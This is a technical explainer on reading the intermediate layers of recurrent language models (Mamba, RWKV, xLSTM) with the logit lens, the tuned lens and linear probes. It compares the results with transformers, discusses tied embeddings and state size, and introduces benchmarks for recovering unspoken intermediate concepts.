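# Reading the intermediate layers of recurrent language models: logit lens, tuned lens and linear probes on Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM

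## What do these tools read, and what is there to read in a recurrent model?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through dozens of layers, and researchers have a few simple tools for decoding the intermediate results, called activations. The logit lens and the tuned lens turn activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to identify a chosen property, such as whether a statement in the text is true.

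Researchers developed these tools mostly on transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer stores a record of every earlier token and reads from it through a mechanism called attention, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent language models such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM instead carry the past forward in a fixed number of values, called the recurrent state, which they update at every token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reported that their largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, outperformed transformers of the same size and matched some of twice the size. Recurrent layers have since entered commercial systems, including an NVIDIA model that combines them with attention, which Wang and Reid (2026) studied in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. The tools can therefore be applied to a new kind of network, which holds part of what it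 computes in a recurrent state that transformers do not have.

### The residual stream and the logit lens

At the input, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block normalises the current vector $h$ (roughly, rescales it to a standard size), computes an update from it, and adds the update to the original:

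$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ counts the blocks, and $F_\ell$ is everything block $\ell$ does, including its normalisation. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Engineers call this design "pre-norm" because the normalisation is applied to each block's input and doesn't change the running total. After the last block, the model normalises $h$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to produce one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

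Since every block only adds to the stream, the final logits are a function of the vector at any intermediate block plus all the updates still to come:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big] W_U$$

The logit lens leaves the sum out:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as though the network ended there. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and tried it on a version of GPT-2 with 48 blocks and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. The predictions from the middle of the network were often wrong but plausible. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens at some intermediate layers completed the last word as "autoreceptor", and the later layers converged on "autoregressive".

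Training does not require the intermediate vectors to make sense when multiplied by $W_U$, but *interpreting GPT* offers two possible reasons why they do. First, a block that adds an update to its input can leave that input unchanged by computing an update of zero, so the stream tends to keep the same coordinates from block to block unless the network gains something by switching. Second, training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the logit lens will work, because a network could rotate the vector at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

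### A layer that the logit lens misreads

A toy model shows what goes wrong and how to fix it. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and the vocabulary has three words. Ignoring normalisation, the unembedding gives "Paris" the score $h_1$, "London" the score $h_2$ and "the" the score $-h_1 - h_2$. Suppose also that the blocks after some middle layer together rotate the vector a quarter turn clockwise and then subtract 1 from its second coordinate, so that $(h_1, h_2)$ becomes $(h_2, -h_1 - 1)$.

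At one token the middle-layer vector is $(0, 2)$. The logit lens scores the three words 0, 2 and −2, which softmax converts to 12% for "Paris", 87% for "London" and 2% for "the". The remaining blocks turn the vector into $(2, -1)$, with scores of 2, −1 and −1, and the model ends up at 91% for "Paris". The lens has the wrong city. It does no better at two other tokens:

| Middle-layer vector | Top word by logit lens | Final vector | Model's actual top word |
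|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | London | (2, −1) | Paris |
| (−3, 0) | the | (0, 2) | London |
| (2, −2) | Paris | (−2, −3) | the |

The information about the right answer is all there at the middle layer, in coordinates that $W_U$ does not expect. An affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, repairs every row of the table at once:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h \mapsto Mh + b$$

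A two-dimensional affine map has six adjustable numbers, and the three pairs of vectors in the table give six equations, so the examples determine the map exactly. In a real network the remaining blocks are not affine, so even the best affine map only approximates them.

### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found both of the toy model's faults in real transformers. The constant shift corresponds to the later blocks adding roughly the same update each time, with an average far from zero. The network comes to rely on this update, but the logit lens leaves it out. The quarter turn corresponds to what they call representational drift. The way the coordinates of the residual stream vary together changed steadily with the distance between layers, often with a sharp jump at the final layer. A few coordinates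 with very large variance, unevenly spread over the layers, worsened the mismatch between layers.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens over others so consistently that its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token.

Their remedy was to learn an affine map for each layer, which they call a translator, and to place it in front of the logit lens:

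$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training leaves the language model itself frozen and adjusts only $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The quantity it minimises is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $p$ for the model's final distribution over the vocabulary and $q_\ell$ for the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, the loss is

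$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\Big]$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and the average $\mathbb{E}$ over many positions in many texts. In the first row of the toy table the logit lens is 1.78 nats (2.6 bits) away from the model's answer, and the map above brings the divergence to zero.

The loss uses the model's own final prediction as the target, not the token that came next in the text. A decoder trained on the true next tokens could learn to predict better than the model, and its output could then reflect information the model had not computed. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's output as the target to remove that incentive. Keeping the model's own $W_U$ also reduces the number of parameters to train. For a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, each layer's translator matrix has about 6.6 million entries, whereas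 a new unembedding for that layer would have nearly 130 million with a vocabulary of about 50,000.

### Linear probes

Both lenses answer in vocabulary items. For a property that no single next token expresses, researchers train a linear probe, which in its commonest form is a logistic regression on the activations:

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

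The experimenter collects texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and records $h$ at a chosen layer and position for each text. They then fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the formula reproduces the labels, and test it on new examples. To predict a number, such as a position or a count, they drop $\sigma$ and fit an ordinary linear regression.

A probe's labels come from outside the model, so the probe can look for a property that never shows up in the model's output. It can also succeed on a property that the model doesn't use, because the activations happen to carry something correlated with it. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum limits how much it can compute by itself, but doesn't remove this problem.

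Researchers were probing recurrent networks before the transformer existed. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained logistic regressions on the internal state of translation systems built from LSTMs, then the dominant recurrent network. They recovered grammatical properties of the source sentence, such as its tense and whether its verb was active or passive. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) tracked the grammatical number of a subject through an LSTM language model token by token, then used their probes to correct the state when the model was about to get the verb wrong. Each layer's state in these networks was a vector of some hundreds or a thousand numbers, about as wide as the layer itself, so a probe could take the whole state as input, which is no longer the case for most of the recurrent models discussed here.

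### How a recurrent block updates and reads its state

A modern recurrent language model has the same outer frame as a transformer: a residual stream, blocks that add to it, and an unembedding at the end. The difference is inside $F$, where a recurrence takes the place of attention. Wang and Reid write it schematically, for one block, as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

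The subscript $t$ is now the position in the text. The block derives an input $x_t$ from the residual stream at that position. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state $s_{t-1}$ is kept, $B_t$ sets how the new input enters, and $C_t$ sets which parts of the state reach the output $y_t$. The term $D_t x_t$ bypasses the state. The block then applies a further gate to $y_t$ and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream to produce its update.

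**Mamba-1** first widens the residual vector, from 2,560 to 5,120 channels in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and uses a short convolution to mix each channel with its values at the last few tokens. Danielle and Paulo, in an introduction to Mamba for interpretability researchers, describe the next step one channel at a time. Each channel $e$ has its own state of 16 numbers. From the whole input vector $x_t$, the block computes a positive step size $\Delta_{t,e}$ for each channel and two vectors of length 16, $B_t$ and $C_t$, that all channels share. It multiplies each of the 16 old values by a decay factor $\exp(\Delta_{t,e} A_{e,n})$, which lies between 0 and 1 because the learned $A_{e,n}$ is always negative, and adds the matching entry of $\Delta_{t,e} B_t x_{t,e}$. The output is the dot product of $C_t$ with the 16 new values, plus the shortcut term.

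The step size does most of the selecting. Gu and Dao show that with a single state value per channel, and simple settings for the rest, the update reduces to a classical gate:

$$s_t = (1 - g_t)\, s_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1. A run of a hundred tokens with $g_t = 0.01$ leaves 37% of the old value in place. One token with $g_t = 0.9$ leaves 10%. The model computes $g_t$ from the input, so it can pass over filler words almost without touching the state and overwrite most of it at a change of subject.

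**Mamba-2** groups its channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and uses one decay factor $a_t$ for everything in a head, where Mamba-1 has a separate factor for each channel and state value. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, accepted this slightly less expressive recurrence in return for much faster training and room for a larger state. The state of a head is a matrix with one row per channel:

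$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t C_t$$

again with the shortcut left out. Writing the recurrence out as a sum over earlier positions gives a better idea of what the matrix contains:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (a_{j+1} \cdots a_t)\,(B_j \cdot C_t)\, x_j$$

Every past input $x_j$ is still in the state, scaled down by the decays since position $j$ and multiplied by the vector $B_j$. Each one contributes to the output in proportion to the match between $B_j$ and the current token's vector $C_t$. This is attention without the softmax, with $B$ as the key, $C$ as the query and $x$ as the value. But a transformer stores a separate key and value for each position, while the recurrent model adds them all into one matrix, where entries with similar keys overlap.

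The state of **RWKV** is a vector in version 4 and a matrix for each of several heads in version 5. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) worked with both versions in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* In version 4, each channel keeps a running sum of past values $v_j$ weighted by $e^{k_j}$ and a running sum of the weights alone. Both sums shrink at each step by a factor that the channel learned in training. The output is the first sum divided by the second, a weighted average of the past in which the current token has a weight of its own, so Gu and Dao describe the mechanism as a ratio of two state-space models. Version 5 drops the division and accumulates products of key and value vectors, $S_t = \text{diag}(w)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$, much as Mamba-2 does. The decay factors $w$ in version 5 do not depend on the input.

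**xLSTM** is a 2024 extension of the LSTM, and its mLSTM block also keeps a matrix:

$$S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + i_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \frac{S_t q_t}{\max(|n_t^\top q_t|, 1)}$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are each a single number per head that depends on the input. The forget gate sets the decay, which therefore resembles Mamba-2's, and the separate input gate controls how strongly the new token enters. The extra vector $n_t$ tracks the accumulated weight and keeps the output in a reasonable range, as the denominator does in RWKV-4. The output gate $o_t$ scales each channel of the result.

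### How large the state is

The models have similar equations, but the size of their state differs by a factor of two hundred. The counts below are calculated from the dimensions of five released models. They exclude smaller sets of stored values, such as the last few inputs that Mamba keeps for its convolution, the previous token's input in RWKV, and the vector $n_t$ in xLSTM.

| Model | Residual width | Make-up of the state in one block | State values per block | State ÷ width |
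|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 2,560 | 5,120 channels × 16 | 81,920 | 32 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 2,560 | 80 heads × 64 × 128 | 655,360 | 256 |
| RWKV-4 3B | 2,560 | 2,560 channels × 2 sums | 5,120 | 2 |
| RWKV-5 7B | 4,096 | 64 heads × 64 × 64 | 262,144 | 64 |
| xLSTM 7B | 4,096 | 8 heads × 256 × 512 | 1,048,576 | 256 |

Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with the same residual width as the two Mamba models, stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each for every token in each of its 32 blocks. Across all 64 of its blocks, Mamba-1 has as many state values as Pythia accumulates in 32 tokens, and Mamba-2 has as many as Pythia accumulates in 256. Beyond those lengths, the recurrent models store fewer values than Pythia for the same text, and the gap widens with every token. Dao and Gu trained small Mamba-2 models to recall many key–value pairs from earlier in a sequence, and recall improved each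 time they raised the number of state values per channel, from 16 to 64 and then to 256.

The Mamba models have 64 blocks to Pythia's 32 because a transformer layer has separate attention and feed-forward parts, whose functions Gu and Dao merged into one smaller block. Two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. A lens therefore gives twice as many readings on a Mamba model, and the two architectures have to be compared by relative depth, since block 20 is almost two-thirds of the way through Pythia but less than a third of the way through Mamba.

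### Two places to read

Two sets of numbers can be read from a recurrent block at any moment. The residual stream $h$ belongs to one token position, while the state $s$ compresses everything up to and including that position. Wang and Reid call them two simultaneous observation points and warn against thinking of them as separate memory systems, because at every block the stream supplies what enters the state, and whatever the block extracts from the state goes back into the stream.

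However, in the Mamba-2 sum above, a past input reaches the residual stream at position $t$ only to the extent that $C_t$ matches the key it is stored under. Suppose the first sentence of a text gives a character's home town and the tenth is a question about it. In between, the town can stay in the state without being read into the residual stream, so a lens on the stream at those positions could miss it even though the model still stores it. In a transformer, the stored keys and values of the first sentence could still be inspected token by token. A recurrent model discards its old residual vectors, and beyond the next few tokens they can affect later positions within the same block only through the state.

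There is good reason to expect the lenses to work on the residual stream of a recurrent model. The derivation of the logit lens required blocks that add to a running total, followed by a final normalisation and unembedding, but it did not depend on whether $F$ contained attention, a recurrence or anything else. Paulo and colleagues also argue that the method conceptually depends on only one feature of transformers, the pre-norm residual block, which modern recurrent models share. This does not settle how well the lens will work, because drift between layers depends on what the network learned, and details such as whether the model uses the same matrix at input and output can affect the results at particular depths. Linear probes require even less of the architecture, since they can be applied to any vector.

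The logit lens cannot be applied directly to the state. The unembedding of Mamba-2 2.7B takes a vector of 2,560 numbers, and one block's state has 655,360. Cutting the state into 256 pieces of the right length would produce meaningless scores, because the state's coordinates have no fixed relation to the vocabulary. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace $s$ in the schematic equation by $Qs$, $A_t$ by $QA_tQ^{-1}$, $B_t$ by $QB_t$ and $C_t$ by $C_tQ^{-1}$. Every output $y_t$ stays the same, though every number in the state may change. (In Mamba-1, where $A_t$ is diagonal, only reorderings and rescalings of the state values keep that form; the single decay factor in a Mamba-2 head allows far more.) In the residual stream, by contrast, a comparable change of coordinates would also have to change $W_U$, so the logit lens, which uses $W_U$, would still work. In Mamba-3, a later version,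 the state coordinates also rotate from one token to the next, so Wang and Reid had to choose a frame of reference before they could average anything across positions.

A trained translator like the tuned lens could in principle map the state into the residual stream's coordinates. But for each Mamba-2 block it would need a matrix of 2,560 by 655,360 entries, or 1.7 billion numbers, which is more than half the whole model's parameter count. A linear probe for a single yes-or-no property is far smaller, with one weight for each of the 655,360 state values. With only a few thousand labelled examples, though, it can fit almost any labelling of its training set, so only its performance on new examples is informative. The state lens of Wang and Reid averages the derivative along the model's own path from state to words, through $C_t$, the gate, the output projection and all the later blocks, so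 it doesn't require training a decoder.

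## Do decoded predictions improve layer by layer as they do in transformers?

Applying a lens at every layer gives a sequence of next-token distributions called the prediction trajectory. In transformers, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's trajectory converges smoothly on the model's final prediction, and each layer predicts the text better than the one before. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on recurrent models, training tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-4 with 3 billion. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and trained the lenses on a slice of the validation set of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Mamba, RWKV-4 and the Pythia transformers were all trained on the Pile's training set, so differences between their lenses don't come from differences in training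 text.

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, plots the lens's loss against the fraction of the model's depth for Pythia 1.4B, Mamba 1.4B and RWKV 1.5B on the same graph. The loss, in bits per byte, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the lens gives to the actual next token, averaged over the text and divided by the token's length in bytes. For example, if the lens gives a four-byte token a probability of one in sixteen, the loss is 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Perplexity is the same loss on an exponential scale, so the two rise and fall together.

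The tuned lens also works on recurrent models. Its loss was lower than the logit lens's at every layer and fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. However, Mamba's tuned lens did worse than the other two at the same relative depth, and an appendix to the 2024 version shows the same gap at every model size Paulo and colleagues compared. With the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV-4 had similar losses in the later layers, but Mamba's was much higher in the early ones. Mamba isn't a worse language model than Pythia, so the difference must come from how its intermediate layers relate to its output.

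A lens that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would lose 15.6 bits per token, or about 4 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. The plot's vertical axis runs to 35. Early losses that far above 4 come from a lens putting nearly all its probability on the wrong token, not from vague predictions.

### From the word just read to the next one

Paulo and colleagues chart the tuned lens's top word by layer and position in Mamba-130M, a small model with 24 blocks, on a repetitive prompt of phrases such as "like this" and "like that". In the early layers, the top word is wrong because it is the word the model has just read. In the later layers, it is the word the model predicts will come next. At a position holding "like", for example, the top word changes from "like" to a continuation such as "this".

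A transformer's trajectory usually starts from a poor guess about the next word, whereas this one starts from a copy of the current word. The chart covers only one short prompt, though, in which "like" is often a sensible prediction as well as a word the model has just read. Paulo and colleagues don't count how often the lens returns the input over a larger text, so we can't tell from this example how many layers the copying lasts in the larger Mamba models.

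They attribute Mamba's high early losses to its tied embeddings, which means it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. RWKV-4 and Pythia have a separate matrix for each job. They state this as the cause in the main text but offer it only as a hypothesis in the appendix. The experiment supports the more cautious wording, because its only tied models are Mambas, which also differ from RWKV-4 and Pythia in several other ways.

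### Why a tied matrix returns the input

The toy vocabulary from the previous section, in which "Paris", "London" and "the" score $h_1$, $h_2$ and $-h_1 - h_2$, shows how the copying arises. In a tied model, the same coefficients are also the words' input vectors, so "Paris" enters the network as $(1, 0)$, "London" as $(0, 1)$ and "the" as $(-1, -1)$. Here is what the logit lens gives before any block has acted, again ignoring normalisation:

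| Word just read | Input vector | Scores for Paris, London, the | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | Paris (67%) |
| London | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −1 | London (67%) |
| the | (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2 | the (91%) |

Every word's vector decodes to that same word. A word's score for itself is the dot product of its vector with itself, or the vector's squared length. Another word can score higher only if its vector is longer and points in a similar direction.

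In a real model the effect is far stronger. Suppose the residual stream has 2,560 numbers and every token vector has length 1. Normalisation stretches the input vector to a length of about 51 (the square root of 2,560), so the current token scores about 51. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size have a cosine of around 0.02, so most other tokens score between −1 and 1. The probability of the true next token is then around $e^{-50}$. This gives a loss of more than 70 bits, or about 18 bits per byte, which is the same order of magnitude as the early losses in the plot.

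In an untied model, the logit lens can't simply decode a token's input vector back into that token. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input and output vectors in two untied transformers. The average cosine was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors are practically unrelated unless one is first transformed into the other.

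So tying can account for a bad logit lens at the input. But the example from Mamba-130M came from a tuned lens, and its translator has an affine map with which to undo the copying. In the toy model, suppose that "the" always follows a city and that either city is equally likely to follow "the". One matrix is enough:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It sends both cities to $(-1, -1)$, which decodes to "the" with 91% probability, and it sends "the" to $(2, 2)$, which decodes to each city with 50% probability. At the input of a real model, the best translator would likewise give a rough table of which tokens tend to follow the current one. A token seldom follows itself, so training heavily penalises a translator for copying the input. Tying alone therefore doesn't explain why a fully trained lens would still return the input.

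### What happens in tied transformers

The early layers of GPT-2, a tied transformer, behave quite differently. *interpreting GPT* reports that with the logit lens they "almost never look like the input". After the first of 48 blocks, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token, as measured by KL divergence. After readers pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, nostalgebraist also measured everything relative to the input and found that the jump away from the input was smaller but still there. GPT-2 does keep traces of the input, though they rarely become the top prediction. The current token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000, and in one example the rare word "plasma" stayed prominent for many layers.

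A tuned lens on the same model doesn't return the input either. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the lenses released by Belrose and colleagues to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models, and grouped the top word at each layer by how common it is in Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top words at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. GPT2-XL showed a similar pattern. These ten tokens account for roughly a quarter of all text, so a lens that copied its input would choose them about a quarter of the time. The lenses instead favour words that are common everywhere, which is sensible when they have almost no context. Around 80% of those first-layer guesses in Pythia changed by the final layer.

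But GPT-2 isn't typical of transformers with tied embeddings. BLOOM and OPT-125M also have tied embeddings and no recurrence, and they are the two models in which Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens returned the input in more than half the layers. The table compares them with the others.

| Model | How it reads the past | Tied? | Separate feed-forward part? | Position vector added at the input? | What the lenses give in early layers |
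|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | recurrence | yes | no | no | the input token (tuned lens, one example) |
| RWKV-4 | recurrence | no | yes | no | a lower loss than Mamba's |
| Pythia | attention | no | yes | no | very common words (tuned lens) |
| GPT-2 | attention | yes | yes | yes | rarely the input token (logit lens) |
| OPT-125M | attention | yes | yes | yes | often the input token (logit lens) |
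| BLOOM | attention | yes | yes | no | often the input token (logit lens) |

All three models that return the input have tied input and output embeddings, and two of them are transformers, so recurrence isn't needed for the effect. Recurrence doesn't seem to be enough to produce it either, because RWKV-4 is recurrent and untied, and its lens does better than Mamba's. GPT-2 is an exception, so tying alone doesn't explain the effect. Tying guarantees a copy of the input only before the first block, and how long the copy lasts depends on how quickly the blocks overwrite it.

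### What else could slow Mamba down

Mamba has about twice as many blocks as a transformer of the same size, and the usual penalty on large weights tends to make each block's update smaller in a deeper network. In the toy tied model, adding $(-1, -1)$ to the input vector of "Paris" gives $(0, -1)$, which decodes to "the". Adding half of that gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which still decodes to "Paris". If Mamba split the change evenly over two blocks, the output of the first would still decode to the input token.

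However, this predicts a difference per block, but Paulo and colleagues compare the models by relative depth. Two blocks out of 64 are the same fraction of the network as one out of 32, so having twice as many blocks would explain a gap only at the first reading. For Mamba to be worse over a longer stretch, its representation must also change more slowly for a given share of its depth. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) matches Mamba-2.8B's depth by including Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer with 64 layers, but that model is more than ten times larger.

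**Mamba has no separate feed-forward network.** A transformer layer has a wide one after attention, and RWKV-4 has an equivalent. This network processes one token at a time, which suits it to replacing a word with a guess about what follows it. Some evidence suggests that transformers do an unusual amount of work in their first layer. When Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, removing the first did serious damage, while removing any other barely changed the model's predictions. If Mamba can't make such a large change in a single block, the input could stay visible for longer. But OPT-125M and BLOOM both have feed-forward networks and still return the input, so having one doesn't guarantee that the copy disappears.

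Mamba's lack of position vectors looks like the weakest candidate explanation. GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to the token's own vector before the first block, which could blur the copy. Mamba adds none because its recurrence already processes the text in order. But OPT-125M also adds position vectors and still returns the input, and Pythia doesn't add them.

A tuned lens translator applies the same affine map to every text, so it works best when the blocks above it treat every text in roughly the same way. Wang and Reid tested whether this holds in Mamba-2. At 200 positions in different texts, they computed the matrix of derivatives that links a change in the residual stream at one layer to the resulting change at the end. If the later blocks acted identically on every text, any two of these matrices would have a cosine similarity of 1. The average was 0.03 at the first layer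 they tested, 0.16 halfway up and 0.54 at block 56 of 64. Any fixed map will therefore work poorly in Mamba-2's early layers. Wang and Reid didn't make the same measurement on a transformer, so it's unclear whether Mamba-2 is unusual.

### An unfinished lens

The lens may also have been undertrained. In the original recipe, every translator starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens, which in a tied model copies the input. Training then takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, with a shrinking step size. The recipe also clips the gradients to a fixed maximum, so a translator that starts out very wrong can't compensate by taking much larger steps. An untied model's translator doesn't have to unlearn this copying, so it could get further in the same number of steps.

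The study by Lopardo and colleagues comes closest to a test. They trained tuned lenses on three pairs of transformers, one tied and one untied in each pair, and measured the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The numbers below are for the lens at the input layer, before any block.

| Tied model | Divergence | Untied model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 bits |
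| GPT-Neo-2.7B | about 17 bits | Pythia-2.8B | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | about 25 bits | Qwen3-8B | about 12 bits |

In all three pairs, the tied model's lens was worse in the early layers, as Paulo and colleagues' explanation predicts, even though none of the models was recurrent. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the gap to how tied models learn. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from its use at the output. After training, the matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix (an average cosine of 0.72 after the best linear alignment) more than its input matrix (0.53). In their view, the early layers therefore have to work with vectors shaped more for output than for input.

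That account may well be right about the embeddings, but it can't fully explain the largest gaps. A lens that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. That limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and 17.2 for Qwen3, which has about 152,000 tokens. The tied lenses, at 17 and 25 bits, did worse than a lens with no information. Yet with its matrix set to zero, a translator ignores its input, and its constant vector can still encode roughly how common each word is. A lens that does worse than this has not finished training, however good or bad the underlying vectors are. Divergences of this size would result if a copy of the input remained and the lens still gave it most of the probability.

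The OLMo pair is more convincing, because both lenses are well below the limit and the two models share an architecture. However, the gap between them is only 2.2 bits, and their training runs used different versions of the dataset. The other pairs have bigger confounds, because GPT-Neo and Pythia differ in architecture and the Qwen3 models differ twofold in size. Lopardo and colleagues also note that they had only one training run per setting.

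Tying and underfitting may therefore be parts of one explanation. Tying puts a strong copy of the input into the residual stream, and a short training run may fail to remove it from the lens's output. In GPT-2, the first block suppresses most of the copy before the lens is applied, so the same recipe gives sensible predictions from the first layer on. If Mamba's blocks suppress it more slowly, its translators have more of it to remove. This seems the most likely reading of the results so far, but it would not easily explain a gap in the upper half of the network. In the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 pairs, the tied and untied curves began to converge around layer 10, less than a third of the way up, whereas Paulo and colleagues did not limit Mamba's disadvantage to the lower layers.

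### Separating tying from recurrence

The decisive comparison would be between two Mamba models trained identically on the same text, one tied and one untied, alongside a tied and an untied transformer with the same number of layers. If tying is the cause, the untied Mamba's lens should match those of RWKV-4 and Pythia at the same relative depth, and tying the transformer should raise its early-layer losses. If the recurrence or the block design is the cause, the untied Mamba's lens should still do worse than theirs. Untying the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba would add about 129 million parameters, less than 5% of the total, but the training run would be expensive. No published study appears to have varied tying alone in a modern recurrent model.

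The later work on Mamba-2 doesn't answer this question. Wang and Reid fitted both lenses to Mamba-2 2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, but scored them mainly on whether they recover concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. Next-token prediction was only a secondary check.

Three smaller experiments on the existing models would help narrow down the explanation. One is to count how often the top word at each layer is the current token over ordinary text, since the only evidence so far is a single example from Mamba-130M. Another is to train Mamba's translators for longer, and a third is to start them from a matrix of zeros instead of the identity. If Mamba's disadvantage shrank after either change, the lens would be at fault. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs, so retraining would take little compute.

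The third test subtracts the token's input vector from the residual stream and applies the logit lens to what remains. The subtraction is exact because the stream is a running total. If this brought Mamba's early losses down to RWKV-4's, the tied input vector would be the cause of the difference. The test is reliable only in the first few blocks, because later blocks may cancel the input by writing its negative into the stream, and subtracting it again would then introduce an error.

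## Do the lenses reveal concepts that the model uses but does not say?

A language model often has to work out an intermediate step that it never outputs. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 a prompt that starts "The US state where the Space Needle is located" and ends "shares its northern border with", and the model correctly continued with "Canada". The unspoken step is Seattle, the city where the Space Needle stands, which the prompt doesn't mention and which would be a wrong continuation. The loss in the previous section rewards a lens only for predicting the next token, so it would penalize a lens for producing "Seattle", even though an observer would want to know about that step.

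### Six families of hidden steps

The experimenter has to know the hidden steps in advance to score a lens on them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic wrote six families of prompts for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Each prompt requires at least one known concept that appears neither in its text nor as the predicted next token. Wang and Reid ran the same six families on Mamba-2 2.7B and Pythia-2.8B.

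| Family | Prompts | Concept to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 93 | a link between question and answer, such as Seattle |
| Multilingual | 107 | a step towards an answer in another language, such as "big" for a Chinese antonym of "small" |
| Order of operations | 55 | an intermediate value, such as nine in 3² − 2 |
| Poetry | 98 | a word planned for the next line, read at the line break |
| Association | 102 | an idea that the text evokes without naming it, read at a full stop |
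| Typo | 96 | the correct form of a misspelled word |

The test applies the lens at one chosen position in each prompt. At every block, the lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and the concept's best rank at any block is the one that counts. Pass@k is the fraction of concepts whose best rank is $k$ or better. The recovery score is the area under pass@k on a logarithmic scale, divided by the largest possible area:

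$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{\log_{10} 100}\int_{k=1}^{k=100} \text{pass@}k \;\, d(\log_{10} k)$$

A concept with best rank $r$ contributes about $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} r$ to the score. Rank 1 contributes 1, rank 10 contributes about 0.5, and any rank beyond 100 contributes 0. A score of 0.5 for a family could therefore mean that every concept ranked tenth, or that half ranked first and the rest ranked beyond 100.

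Under the best-rank rule, a lens can also score above zero by chance. A lens that ranked 50,000 words at random, independently at each block, would score about 0.03 over 63 blocks. The score doesn't depend on whether the model answers the question correctly, so a low score can mean either that the lens missed a concept or that the model never computed it.

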